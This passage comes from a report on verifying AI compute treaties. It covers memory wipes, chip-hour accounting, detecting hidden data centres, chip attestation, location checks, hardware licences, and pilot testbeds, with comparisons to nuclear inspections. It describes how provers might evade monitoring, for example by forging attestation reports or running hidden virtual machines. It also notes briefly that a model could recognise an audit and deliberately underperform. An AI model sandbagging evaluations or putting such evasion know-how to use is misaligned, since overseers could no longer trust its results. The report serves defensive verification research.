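4. A machine that has kept the hashes can look them up in time. A machine that has thrown some away to make room would have to recalculate them and would miss the deadline.

The processor that Amodo tested could calculate about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond limit. Recalculating a missing number takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the processor would be too slow. The margin is fairly small. A processor 1.6 times as fast could cheat, so the verifier has to know the fastest hardware the prover could use.

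Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. A simple version of the method would have needed about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, but dividing the memory into smaller blocks made it much faster. Amodo estimates from these measurements that wiping the memory of a tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Doing this once a week would take up 0.4% of the tray's working time.

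Disks are much slower. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space could take more than a day, or about a seventh of the working time if the verifier required a wipe every week. Amodo Design is considering wiping disks in parallel or keeping storage outside the trays. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, reports second-hand that Amodo's own review of the engineering work rated memory wipes "uncertain".

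Cankaya estimates that fetching data from a neighbouring server's memory takes one to two microseconds, so a prover with a millisecond to answer could easily store the numbers on another machine and use the wiped one for its hidden model. The verifier must therefore wipe all connected machines at the same time or disconnect them from one another. A much shorter time limit might also work, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

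Some memory always remains unwiped, because the machine needs software to carry out the wipe. Amodo aims to leave less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). That is too little to hold a large model on one tray, but about 750 trays could together hide the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. It has published wipe times, but not how often the test would fail a compliant machine or pass a non-compliant one.

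### Accounting for chip time

To check whether the declared jobs fill a site's available chip-hours, the verifier starts from the useful speed of one chip. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

That is 29 days on 10,000 chips, or 290,000 chip-days. A customer who rents 100 chips for a month gets only 3,000 chip-days, about 1% of that. A cloud company could rule out such a customer using only its billing records, even if it greatly underestimated the chips' speed.

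The method is much weaker for large sites. Suppose a prover with 10,000 chips declares 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP of work in a year. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, this would keep all the chips busy for the whole year. But if the prover's engineers have secretly reached 5 × 10^14, the declared work takes only 80% of the year, leaving time for another 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or three secret runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

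To rule out even one such run, the verifier would have to know the achievable speed to within about 8%. At a site with 100,000 chips, the margin would be 0.8%. This precision is difficult to reach because the speed depends on the model, software, network and number format. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power draw and best achievable speed as an open research problem.

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by hours and an assumed speed, from an empirical one based on measurements. Power meters can help with the empirical estimate, but a chip's power draw doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does, so engineers would have to calibrate the meter for each type of chip and workload. Replays can also narrow the uncertainty. Cankaya points out that an exact replay can confirm how many requests the prover handled together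 and how it divided the work between chips, both of which affect speed.

Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud providers estimate how fast a customer can compute, as well as the customer's total compute, to catch a developer who splits a run between providers. A customer with a very large cluster would then attract attention even if it left before its total reached the limit. Someone would still have to combine the different providers' records.

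### Finding data centres nobody declared

Meters, taps and wipes all require the verifier to know where the chips are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting secret training and secret data centres into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about advanced hardware. Their effectiveness depends on the size of the site, and a secret run can use a small site if its owner accepts a longer training time. The table assumes the same chip speed as before and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling.

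| Chips | Time for a run of 10^25 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 2,900 | 100 days | 4 megawatts |
| 800 | One year | 1.1 megawatts |

Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. They are most useful for the largest AI campuses, which draw hundreds of megawatts and are hard to disguise. A 14-megawatt site could fit inside an existing industrial building, and a one-megawatt site would look ordinary from above. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification.

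Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal it. Factories and ordinary data centres also give off megawatts of heat, so analysts can use infrared images to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence that a building contains AI chips.

Electricity records have a similar limitation. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Larger runs are easier to notice, but climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw high power for weeks too. Ansari found that no false alarm rate was available for power monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% does not fill that gap, because their classifier used nine counters on each chip rather than a site's electricity meter. Under a treaty, the records might also come from a utility that the suspected government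 controls.

Chip inventories don't depend on how a site looks, but they have to be extremely accurate. If the world had ten million suitable chips and the inventory missed 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. Just 800 chips, or 0.008% of the total, could complete the same run in a year. An inventory that starts at the factory could in principle be that accurate for new chips, but chips sold before it began would be much harder to trace.

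Distributed training weakens all of these methods except the inventory. A developer could divide 10,000 chips among 50 sites, each drawing only about 280 kilowatts. The sites would have to exchange updates, and intelligence agencies could also look for that traffic, but compression like that used for Covenant-72B makes it much smaller. A limit around 10^25 FLOP would therefore depend more on chip inventories and informants than on satellites.

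There appears to be no published estimate of how often these searches would miss a hidden AI site. Real cases can't supply one because nobody knows how many sites remain undiscovered. Governments could get a rough figure from a blind exercise in which one team sets up clusters of different sizes in ordinary buildings and another tries to find them without being told how many there are.

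## Security features already built into chips and clouds

The searches, meters and taps described so far would mostly require new equipment, but Nvidia's current AI chips already sign reports about their own firmware, and cloud companies record who rents which chips and for how long. Companies built these features to protect customers' data, find faults and send bills. They are useful for verification when the prover is a company with limited access to the hardware, but much less useful when the prover is a state that owns the data center.

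### How a chip vouches for itself

Remote attestation on a current Nvidia chip works roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that links the key to Nvidia's own root certificate.
2. When the chip powers on, it checks the signature on its firmware and refuses to run firmware that Nvidia didn't sign. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. Each stage of the start-up hashes the next stage before running it and adds the hash to a register, which is called measured boot. The new value of the register is hash(old value, hash of next stage). Later software can add to the register but can't return it to an earlier value without a restart, so one altered stage changes the final result.
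4. The verifier sends a random number, so that the prover can't reuse an old report.
5. The chip signs the register, its firmware versions and the random number with an attestation key that the fused key has certified.
6. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to Nvidia and compares the measurements with the values that genuine firmware should produce.

In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service for data centres, Nvidia checks the signed evidence itself. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects the evidence and sends it to an Nvidia service, which returns "pass" or "fail". The check runs daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and has a known configuration, but gives no information about the jobs it ran.

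A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor can add evidence about the software. Newer TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures the software loaded at launch. The virtual machine can then request the AI chip's report, set up an encrypted connection to the chip, and send the verifier both the chip's report and the processor's report of its measurements.

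### What the report leaves out

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests that incomplete measurements are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. Suppose an AI service has a setting that turns off its audit log. If the launch measurement covers the program but not its settings, the attestation report is the same whether the log is on or off. The security company Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. An attacker who takes over the operating system can also change a program after launch.

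Even a complete measurement is only a hash, so to learn what the software does, the verifier also needs the source code and a way to confirm that it produces a program with that hash. Gloria Z notes that few software builds are fully reproducible, and AI companies tend to keep their inference code secret.

A workload's purpose is even harder to establish. An approved inference program can answer customers' questions or write thousands of solutions that the company later uses to train another model. The chip would sign the same report in both cases. A verifier would have to track how the outputs are used or require the attested program to restrict them.

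A report covers only one virtual machine, which is the most serious gap for compute accounting. The owner can start a second one on the same server with a different model and no monitoring, and neither machine can detect the other. In Gloria Z's example, 10,000 chips each do 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of their capacity went to undeclared work, that work would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days, even though every declared job had a valid report. Closing the gap would require evidence about the whole chip. One suggestion is to have the chip do a quick calculation on the weights that the owner says are in its fast memory, which it could not finish in time if the memory held something else.

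### Attestable Audits

Attestation is better suited to a small, well-defined task, such as showing that a particular model got a particular score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype for this, built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The developer encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts its test, so that only the TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the score, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model in another TEE, that TEE checks the weights against the published hash and signs each reply, so the customer can tell that it came from the audited model.

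The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors because Nitro Enclaves could not use an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks.

| | In the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | Nvidia L40S chip, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
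| Score on MMLU exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The audit cost about 48 times as much as the same work on the L40S. The TEE accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the lack of an AI chip for a factor of about 22. A million-token test would cost only $58 but take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on AI chips with TEE support to have an overhead as low as five times, but they have not measured it.

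The design allows a developer to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. This weakens the claim, because the signature proves where the compressed model came from but not that both behave alike. The MMLU scores suggest that they behave slightly differently. Attestation also can't show whether a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

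All parties have to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which signature to trust. But every extra machine would hold the weights and the secret test, so one broken TEE could leak them.

### Who offers attested inference

Cloud companies rent out the necessary hardware, but most of the large AI services don't let customers check it. The table combines Gloria Z's account of products in use with Ansari's review of suppliers' documentation from May 2026.

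| Company | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Apple, WhatsApp, Tinfoil | Private AI services in which the user's software checks a report before sending data |
| Google | A private AI service of the same kind, and confidential virtual machines for rent, but no attested inference through Vertex AI, its main service for businesses |
| Amazon Web Services | Nitro Enclaves for rent, but no attested inference through Bedrock, its model service |
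| Microsoft Azure, Tencent | Confidential virtual machines for rent |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | No documented attested inference, although Anthropic has published design material on the subject |

Ansari attributes the gap more to product decisions than to missing technology. Scale may be another obstacle, because large models need many chips. In April, Ansari said TEEs on AI chips were limited to one chip at a time, with wider support expected in a later generation.

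The private services are encouraging for verification because a regulator could use the same procedure as a customer's phone: request a report, check the signature and look up the software in a public log. But their makers designed them to prove that the operator can't read a user's messages, so a regulator would need the attested software to do more, such as record how much computation each request used.

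### When the prover owns the machine

Makers design TEEs mainly to stop hostile software, including software run by an administrator with full control of the operating system. Even so, attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt extracted secrets from Intel's earlier TEE using software alone. Makers can usually patch such flaws, so a verifier has to check the firmware version in each report and reject versions with known weaknesses.

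An attacker with physical access can place a small device between the processor and the memory chips to record or alter the traffic. A TEE encrypts data before it travels to memory, but if the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, the attacker can recognise repeated values and work out a secret key. Researchers published several attacks on current TEEs between 2024 and 2026, some of which needed brief physical access or cheap equipment. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their TEEs' protection.

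Schnabl and colleagues say that memory encryption keeps out physical attackers, among others, although they also cite recent attacks on it. Gloria Z calls extracting keys this way "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting, and the published attacks support that view.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a data leak, because its holder can sign a false report about any software. How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. A developer that rents chips from an independent cloud company has none, so it would need the company's help to forge a report. The cloud company has access, but it would have to involve technicians who might talk, and it could lose its customers if the forgery were discovered.

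A state that owns the data centre can take as long as it likes to attack the chips. If a verifier wants a fresh report from each of 10,000 declared chips, and a technician needs one hour to extract a key, extracting all the keys would take one person about five years but a team of 100 only two and a half weeks. Ansari's argument that states could not afford to attack thousands of chips one by one is convincing only if each attack takes days in a laboratory.

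A state with influence over the manufacturer wouldn't need to open any chips, because whoever controls the manufacturer's root key can certify chips that don't exist. China would have to trust Nvidia, AMD and Intel not to do this for the US government, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Open designs for the security components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, let outsiders inspect the logic, but they would still have to trust whoever makes the chip and installs the key.

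### Locating a chip by its reply time

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance ≈ round-trip time × 100 km per millisecond

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Radio is about 50% faster than fibre, so a careful verifier would allow for 1,500 km. That is still enough to show that a chip answering a server in Singapore is not in China, because even the southern tip of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away.

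Adding delay can't defeat the check, because it only makes the chip look farther away. Leaving a relay in Malaysia doesn't help a smuggler either, because the question would still have to travel to the chip in China and back. The smuggler would need a copy of the chip's key near the server, so the check depends on the key staying secure.

The method is less useful near a border. For a server 150 km from China, the reply would have to arrive within 1 to 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a site in China. Every millisecond that the chip takes to sign the message, or that network equipment delays it, adds 100 km or more to the possible distance. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system could run on several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

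A smuggled chip might not respond, so the verifier needs a list of all the chips that should, and someone has to investigate those that don't. If 1% of 100,000 chips were switched off or under repair on a given day, 1,000 would be unresponsive. For a while, a smuggler could hide 800 missing chips among them, enough for a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP. Inspecting every chip that had been unresponsive for a month would make this much harder.

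### Nvidia's tracking software

Fleet Intelligence began as optional software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person.

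EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Nvidia's tracking software estimates location from communication delays and other measurements. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits or when the tracking requirement starts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties. The software only monitors, and TechSpot notes that it can't disable a chip found in the wrong country.

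The signed integrity check covers only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence also monitors H100 and H200 chips, from the older Hopper generation, but without that check, so an owner who controls the server might be able to feed it false readings.

The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show some of the practical work involved in keeping a reliable inventory. One update fixed an error that displayed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Another let customers automatically remove machines that had been offline for a long period, while keeping a record of the removals, which an export inspector would want to see first. Customers can also download an inventory report signed by Nvidia. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service, but it doesn't show that the underlying data is accurate.

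Fleet Intelligence is a working product for cloud companies that want to show where their chips are. There appears to be no published test of how often it would miss a chip whose owner was trying to hide it.

### What US law may require

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Department of Commerce to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have reached a barred country. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,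 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

The bill is not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last of the lawmakers who had to approve it agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

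The Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks on chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which gives the department a year to impose a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits as one. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require these audits to be random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair, but the department could still choose surprise visits when it writes the rules.

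### Who is renting the chips

Restricted customers can still use chips remotely in a permitted country. On 19 November 2026, the Department of Commerce brought in a rule that requires exporters to have a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would need a little over a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

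The rule relies on paperwork. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checked its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve. The limit applies to linked data centres together, and to access through intermediaries. Companies therefore have to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

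Billing records are the most mature evidence about rented compute. Cloud companies already record the type and number of chips, the network connecting them and the hours used. These records are fairly trustworthy when the customer and the supplier are independent, because the customer would object to being overcharged and the supplier wants payment for every hour. Ansari rates them as deployable now. Customer identity checks get a lower rating, "near-term", mainly because suppliers would have to coordinate.

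AI services keep similar records for inference. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and link requests to an account. Some also let customers choose the region that handles a request, but their records show where the service routed it, not which chip processed it. Logs of request content don't last long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can opt out, so an investigator who arrives two months later may find only billing records.

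These records have three main blind spots:

- **Split jobs.** If every supplier raised an alarm at a tenth of the compute that a forbidden run needs, a customer could stay below the limit by using 11 suppliers, unless they compared records.
- **Front companies.** The named customer may be acting for someone else. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. The US government put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount. Its chips had a known buyer, but that did not settle who was using them.
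- **Chips that nobody rents.** A company that trains on its own chips sends no bill. Its internal records come from the prover alone.

### Meters, licences and guard processors

Chip designers could add features made for verification, such as a meter that counts the operations a chip performs. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, so using those would be the cheapest option. But engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the firmware might alter the readings. A meter's readings also can't show whether a chip was used for training or inference, and the verifier would need readings from every chip used in a run to know the total.

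A licence adds a limit by giving the chip an allowance that shrinks as it works and requiring a signed renewal to continue. An allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about a month at its usual working speed. A regulator that had issued 10,000 such licences would know, without looking at any of the jobs, that those chips could do no more than 10^25 operations in total before renewal. In one design described by RAND, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need about eight years for a run of 10^25 operations. Licensing has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but those customers had little reason to attack the mechanism with laboratory equipment.

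*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes small security blocks that could enforce such licences while taking up little chip area. Even 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a separate guard processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and control all the data that enters or leaves. The guard processor could count operations, record hashes of training data and block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the guard processor would erase its keys or blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Unlike an ordinary attestation report, it could also support a negative claim, such as that the chip did no training in March, because it would monitor all the chip's work.

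FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much the guard processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. In April 2026, Ansari placed FlexHEG at the research stage, without a working prototype. Even a bench prototype would not show whether the enclosure could survive an attack.

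Licences also raise the question of who can refuse to renew them. In August 2025, Nvidia opposed any built-in kill switch, calling it "a permanent flaw beyond user control" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the security concern is real, because anyone who stole the signing key could shut down data centres around the world. Other governments would also object, since a chip that needs American permission every month gives the United States power over its owner. Requiring signatures from several governments would share that power but could let one of them block everyone else. Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement.

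### Why mass production is not enough

Manufacturers have mass-produced chips with TEEs, which shows that the feature is affordable and reliable but also gives attackers an easy supply of chips to practise on. A state can buy the same model that the verifier relies on, ruin a hundred of them in a laboratory and then use only the method that worked. A software update may not fix a weakness in the silicon, and if someone broke the cryptography built into the hardware, owners would have to replace the chips.

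Ansari rated the same attested inference technology against 12 combinations of an opponent's role and capability, and found it adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one. The other three combinations did not apply.

TEEs are at level 9 on NASA's scale for their original purpose of protecting a cloud customer's data from other software on the machine. They are perhaps at level 7 for showing that a semi-trusted company loaded an approved program, since the private AI services already do something similar for their users. They are at about level 3 at best for showing that a hostile state's data centre ran nothing else, because the state can open the machines and no one has shown how to account for a second virtual machine across a whole site. Better resistance to physical attack would solve only the first of these problems.

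## Pilots and tests under attack

Two small companies, Amodo Design and Lucid Computing, are combining taps, re-runs, power meters and attestation into systems that can work in a real data centre. Neither appears to have published results yet. The best-documented trials of verification between rivals are still the nuclear trials of the 1980s, and even in those the host cooperated.

### What counts as a demonstration

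Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a useful standard, the "attacked pilot". In such a pilot, the builders install the whole system on hardware already in use, run it alongside real workloads, and let outsiders attack it under publication rules both sides agreed to beforehand.

Most of the experiments described so far miss at least one of these conditions. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguised training, but they designed both the disguises and the classifier. Outside attackers matter because builders tend to test the attacks they have already thought of. TOPLOC came closer to meeting the conditions because it checked strangers' computers during a live training project, though those strangers had far less to gain from cheating than a state would.

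### Amodo's rack of H200s

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that puts network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. DiFR is the statistical check that compares a model's replies with a re-run. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech* (2026) says the aim is to let outside auditors confirm that a data centre is running an approved model instead of training a new one.

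Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR with accurate logs of the replies. A dishonest provider, however, could answer customers with a cheap model and give the verifier a log produced with the approved one. Combining DiFR with a tap would tie the log to the data that actually left the building, so the provider would have to use the approved model for the real replies or fail the check.

Amodo Design gives no results, cost or timetable for the pilot. The important results would be how often a substituted model passes and how much honest traffic the system cannot match to a declared request. One rack of identical chips is also an easy test for DiFR, because DiFR becomes less sensitive when it has to allow for several kinds of hardware.

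Lucid Computing summarises the grades in Amodo's status report on the wider project. The algorithms for re-running workloads have made significant progress, but most of the work needed to deploy them has not. Amodo grades several tasks "not on track", including securing the machine that does the re-runs, reporting the results, making sure nobody has bypassed a tap, and physical security with audits. Test attacks on the re-run system have not started. These grades are fairly credible because Amodo has a commercial interest in sounding more optimistic.

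Journalists have begun to cover the work, including in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an August article in TIME. Free Times objects that neither Amodo's method nor Lucid's can find training in hidden data centres, and that both depend on the goodwill of the inspected party. The objection about hidden data centres is correct, and Lucid concedes it. Installation does depend on goodwill, but a system that survived a serious attack would depend less on it once running.

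### Lucid's testbed

Lucid is setting up its testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first version adds equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each. The table matches Lucid's three claims with some of the attacks on its list.

| Claim | Evidence | A relevant attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A control card starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs its identity, which auditors compare with its physical location | Replace the memory chip that holds the firmware |
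| How the owner uses them | A separate computer compares a signed list of declared jobs with power and network measurements | Falsify the power readings or send traffic by a hidden route |
| Which model they have loaded | Trusted execution environments on the processors and AI chips sign a report | Forge the report |

A programmable network card and a traffic limiter also restrict what can enter or leave. Lucid's system records measurements of the traffic but never keeps a full copy, which protects users' data but leaves less to re-run than Amodo's approach. Lucid plans to add re-runs later. After each check, the system issues a receipt that includes a hash of the previous receipt, so nobody can delete the record of a failed check unnoticed.

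The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Both have promised to publish the results even if the system fails. One important advantage over an ordinary security audit is that the attackers work for the organisation that owns the building, so they can have the same physical access as a dishonest prover. But unless an intelligence agency helps them, they will have far less than the 1,000 people and $1 billion in RAND's top category of attacker.

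Lucid has set four targets:

- estimate computation from power use to within 10% of H100 benchmarks;
- detect an unauthorised move of the chips;
- detect network traffic above an agreed limit;
- fix every flaw that the attackers find and that the standard scale for software vulnerabilities rates "high" or "critical".

The power target is reasonable for 16 chips, which can do only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. It is far too loose for a site with 100,000 chips, where a consistent 10% error could hide twelve 10^25 FLOP runs a year.

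The detection targets don't specify a number of attempts. If the attackers moved a server 20 times and the system detected every move, the chance of missing a move could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 detections in a row.

Amodo Design describes Lucid Computing as already operating the testbed, but Lucid writes as if the project is just starting and expects it to take 18 months. Lucid says the design is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. If every eight-chip server needed one control card and one network card, a 100,000-chip site would need 25,000 cards, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had altered or bypassed any of them.

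### Private tests on a private model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has already carried out a different demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. It addressed a problem that affects most outside evaluations: the developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its test questions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how the organisations could inspect the code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Each would learn the result without seeing another's data.

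The *Attestable Audits* prototype did something similar, but its researchers filled every role themselves. The newer exchange involved a government body and a leading developer, so it is better evidence that real organisations can agree on the code and the procedure. Harack mentions no attempt to break the system.

The participants had to trust the hardware. Harack considers the technology good enough for commercial models but thinks it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

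Harack also believes that organisations could use the approach at scale today. That is plausible for many audits of small and medium-sized models. But *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with which Harack is affiliated, more cautiously calls the technology available "at a limited scale".

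Harack argues that code can be a better inspector than a person. Both sides can examine every byte of a program and check that it keeps only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers what they saw. This is an advantage over nuclear inspections, but reading the code doesn't show that the chip runs it faithfully. The exchange also concerned a test on chosen data, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's other chips were doing.

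### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty more than a decade later. One reason was doubt about whether Soviet tests could be measured accurately from a distance. Rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than rock under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada's tests made Soviet explosions look too large.

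The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. Electrical pulses measure how much of the cable is left at each moment, and engineers use this to calculate the speed of the shock wave and then the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which didn't require American engineers to work beside Soviet bombs.

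The two governments tried both methods in 1988. Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure a US explosion on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, to measure a Soviet one on 14 September. For each explosion, both countries measured the shock wave in the ground nearby and used seismic stations far away.

The experiment gave seismologists an explosion of known size that they could use to correct their formulas. It also showed that each country could bring equipment and staff to the other's secret test site and get usable measurements. In June 1990, the two presidents signed new verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. The rules let the host fit devices to the visitors' cables so that the cables wouldn't pick up information about the bomb.

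An AI trial could copy much of this. Both countries could install their instruments side by side at one site in each country, measure a computing job of known size and compare the results. This would show whether a disagreement came from the instruments or from the site, which is hard to work out after one country has accused the other.

The measurement carries over less well. An explosion has one size and is obvious to anyone at the test site, whereas a data centre runs many jobs, and the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. The 1988 teams could also rely on instruments that had already measured many explosions, but taps for AI clusters have no such record.

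### Measuring warheads without revealing them

Inspectors later measured weapons as well as explosions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose first stage was identical. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains. It argues that AI has no comparable signal, because nothing outside a model shows whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

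That argument is strong for a model's behaviour but weaker for compute, because training leaves physical signs in power use and network traffic. A prover can still disguise these signs more easily than it can disguise neutrons from a warhead.

In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. A detector on the launch tube picked up gamma rays from both uranium and plutonium, so it could confirm that a warhead was present. A detailed spectrum can also reveal how a warhead works, so engineers went on to develop the information barriers described earlier.

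Britain and Norway practised a complete inspection in 2009 with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. This approach should carry over easily to AI inspections. A government could rehearse with an open model in place of its secret one, and each side would learn the other's concerns.

In 2016, physicists at Princeton and their colleagues tested a way to compare two objects without recording what either looks like. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead would leave. Neutrons passing through the inspected object then add the positive. If the object is genuine, every detector ends with about the same count, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on which object, so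 a host that loaded a false pattern would risk being caught. The physicists used metal cubes rather than warheads, but their experiment is still a useful precedent because it combined secrecy with an unpredictable choice by the verifier, as several of the AI designs do.

### Willing hosts and determined opponents

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, neither government tried to hide or disguise its explosion, so the experiment tested accuracy and logistics between rivals but not evasion. Today's AI pilots have not tested evasion either, and that would need to happen before a treaty could rely on their methods.

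| | Willing host | Determined opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Shares wiring plans and lets engineers check every cable | Leaves a cable or a room full of chips off the plans |
| Faults | Reports them and helps to find the cause | Uses them as cover for cheating |
| Preparation | Attackers have a few weeks or months | Attackers practise for years on copies of the equipment |
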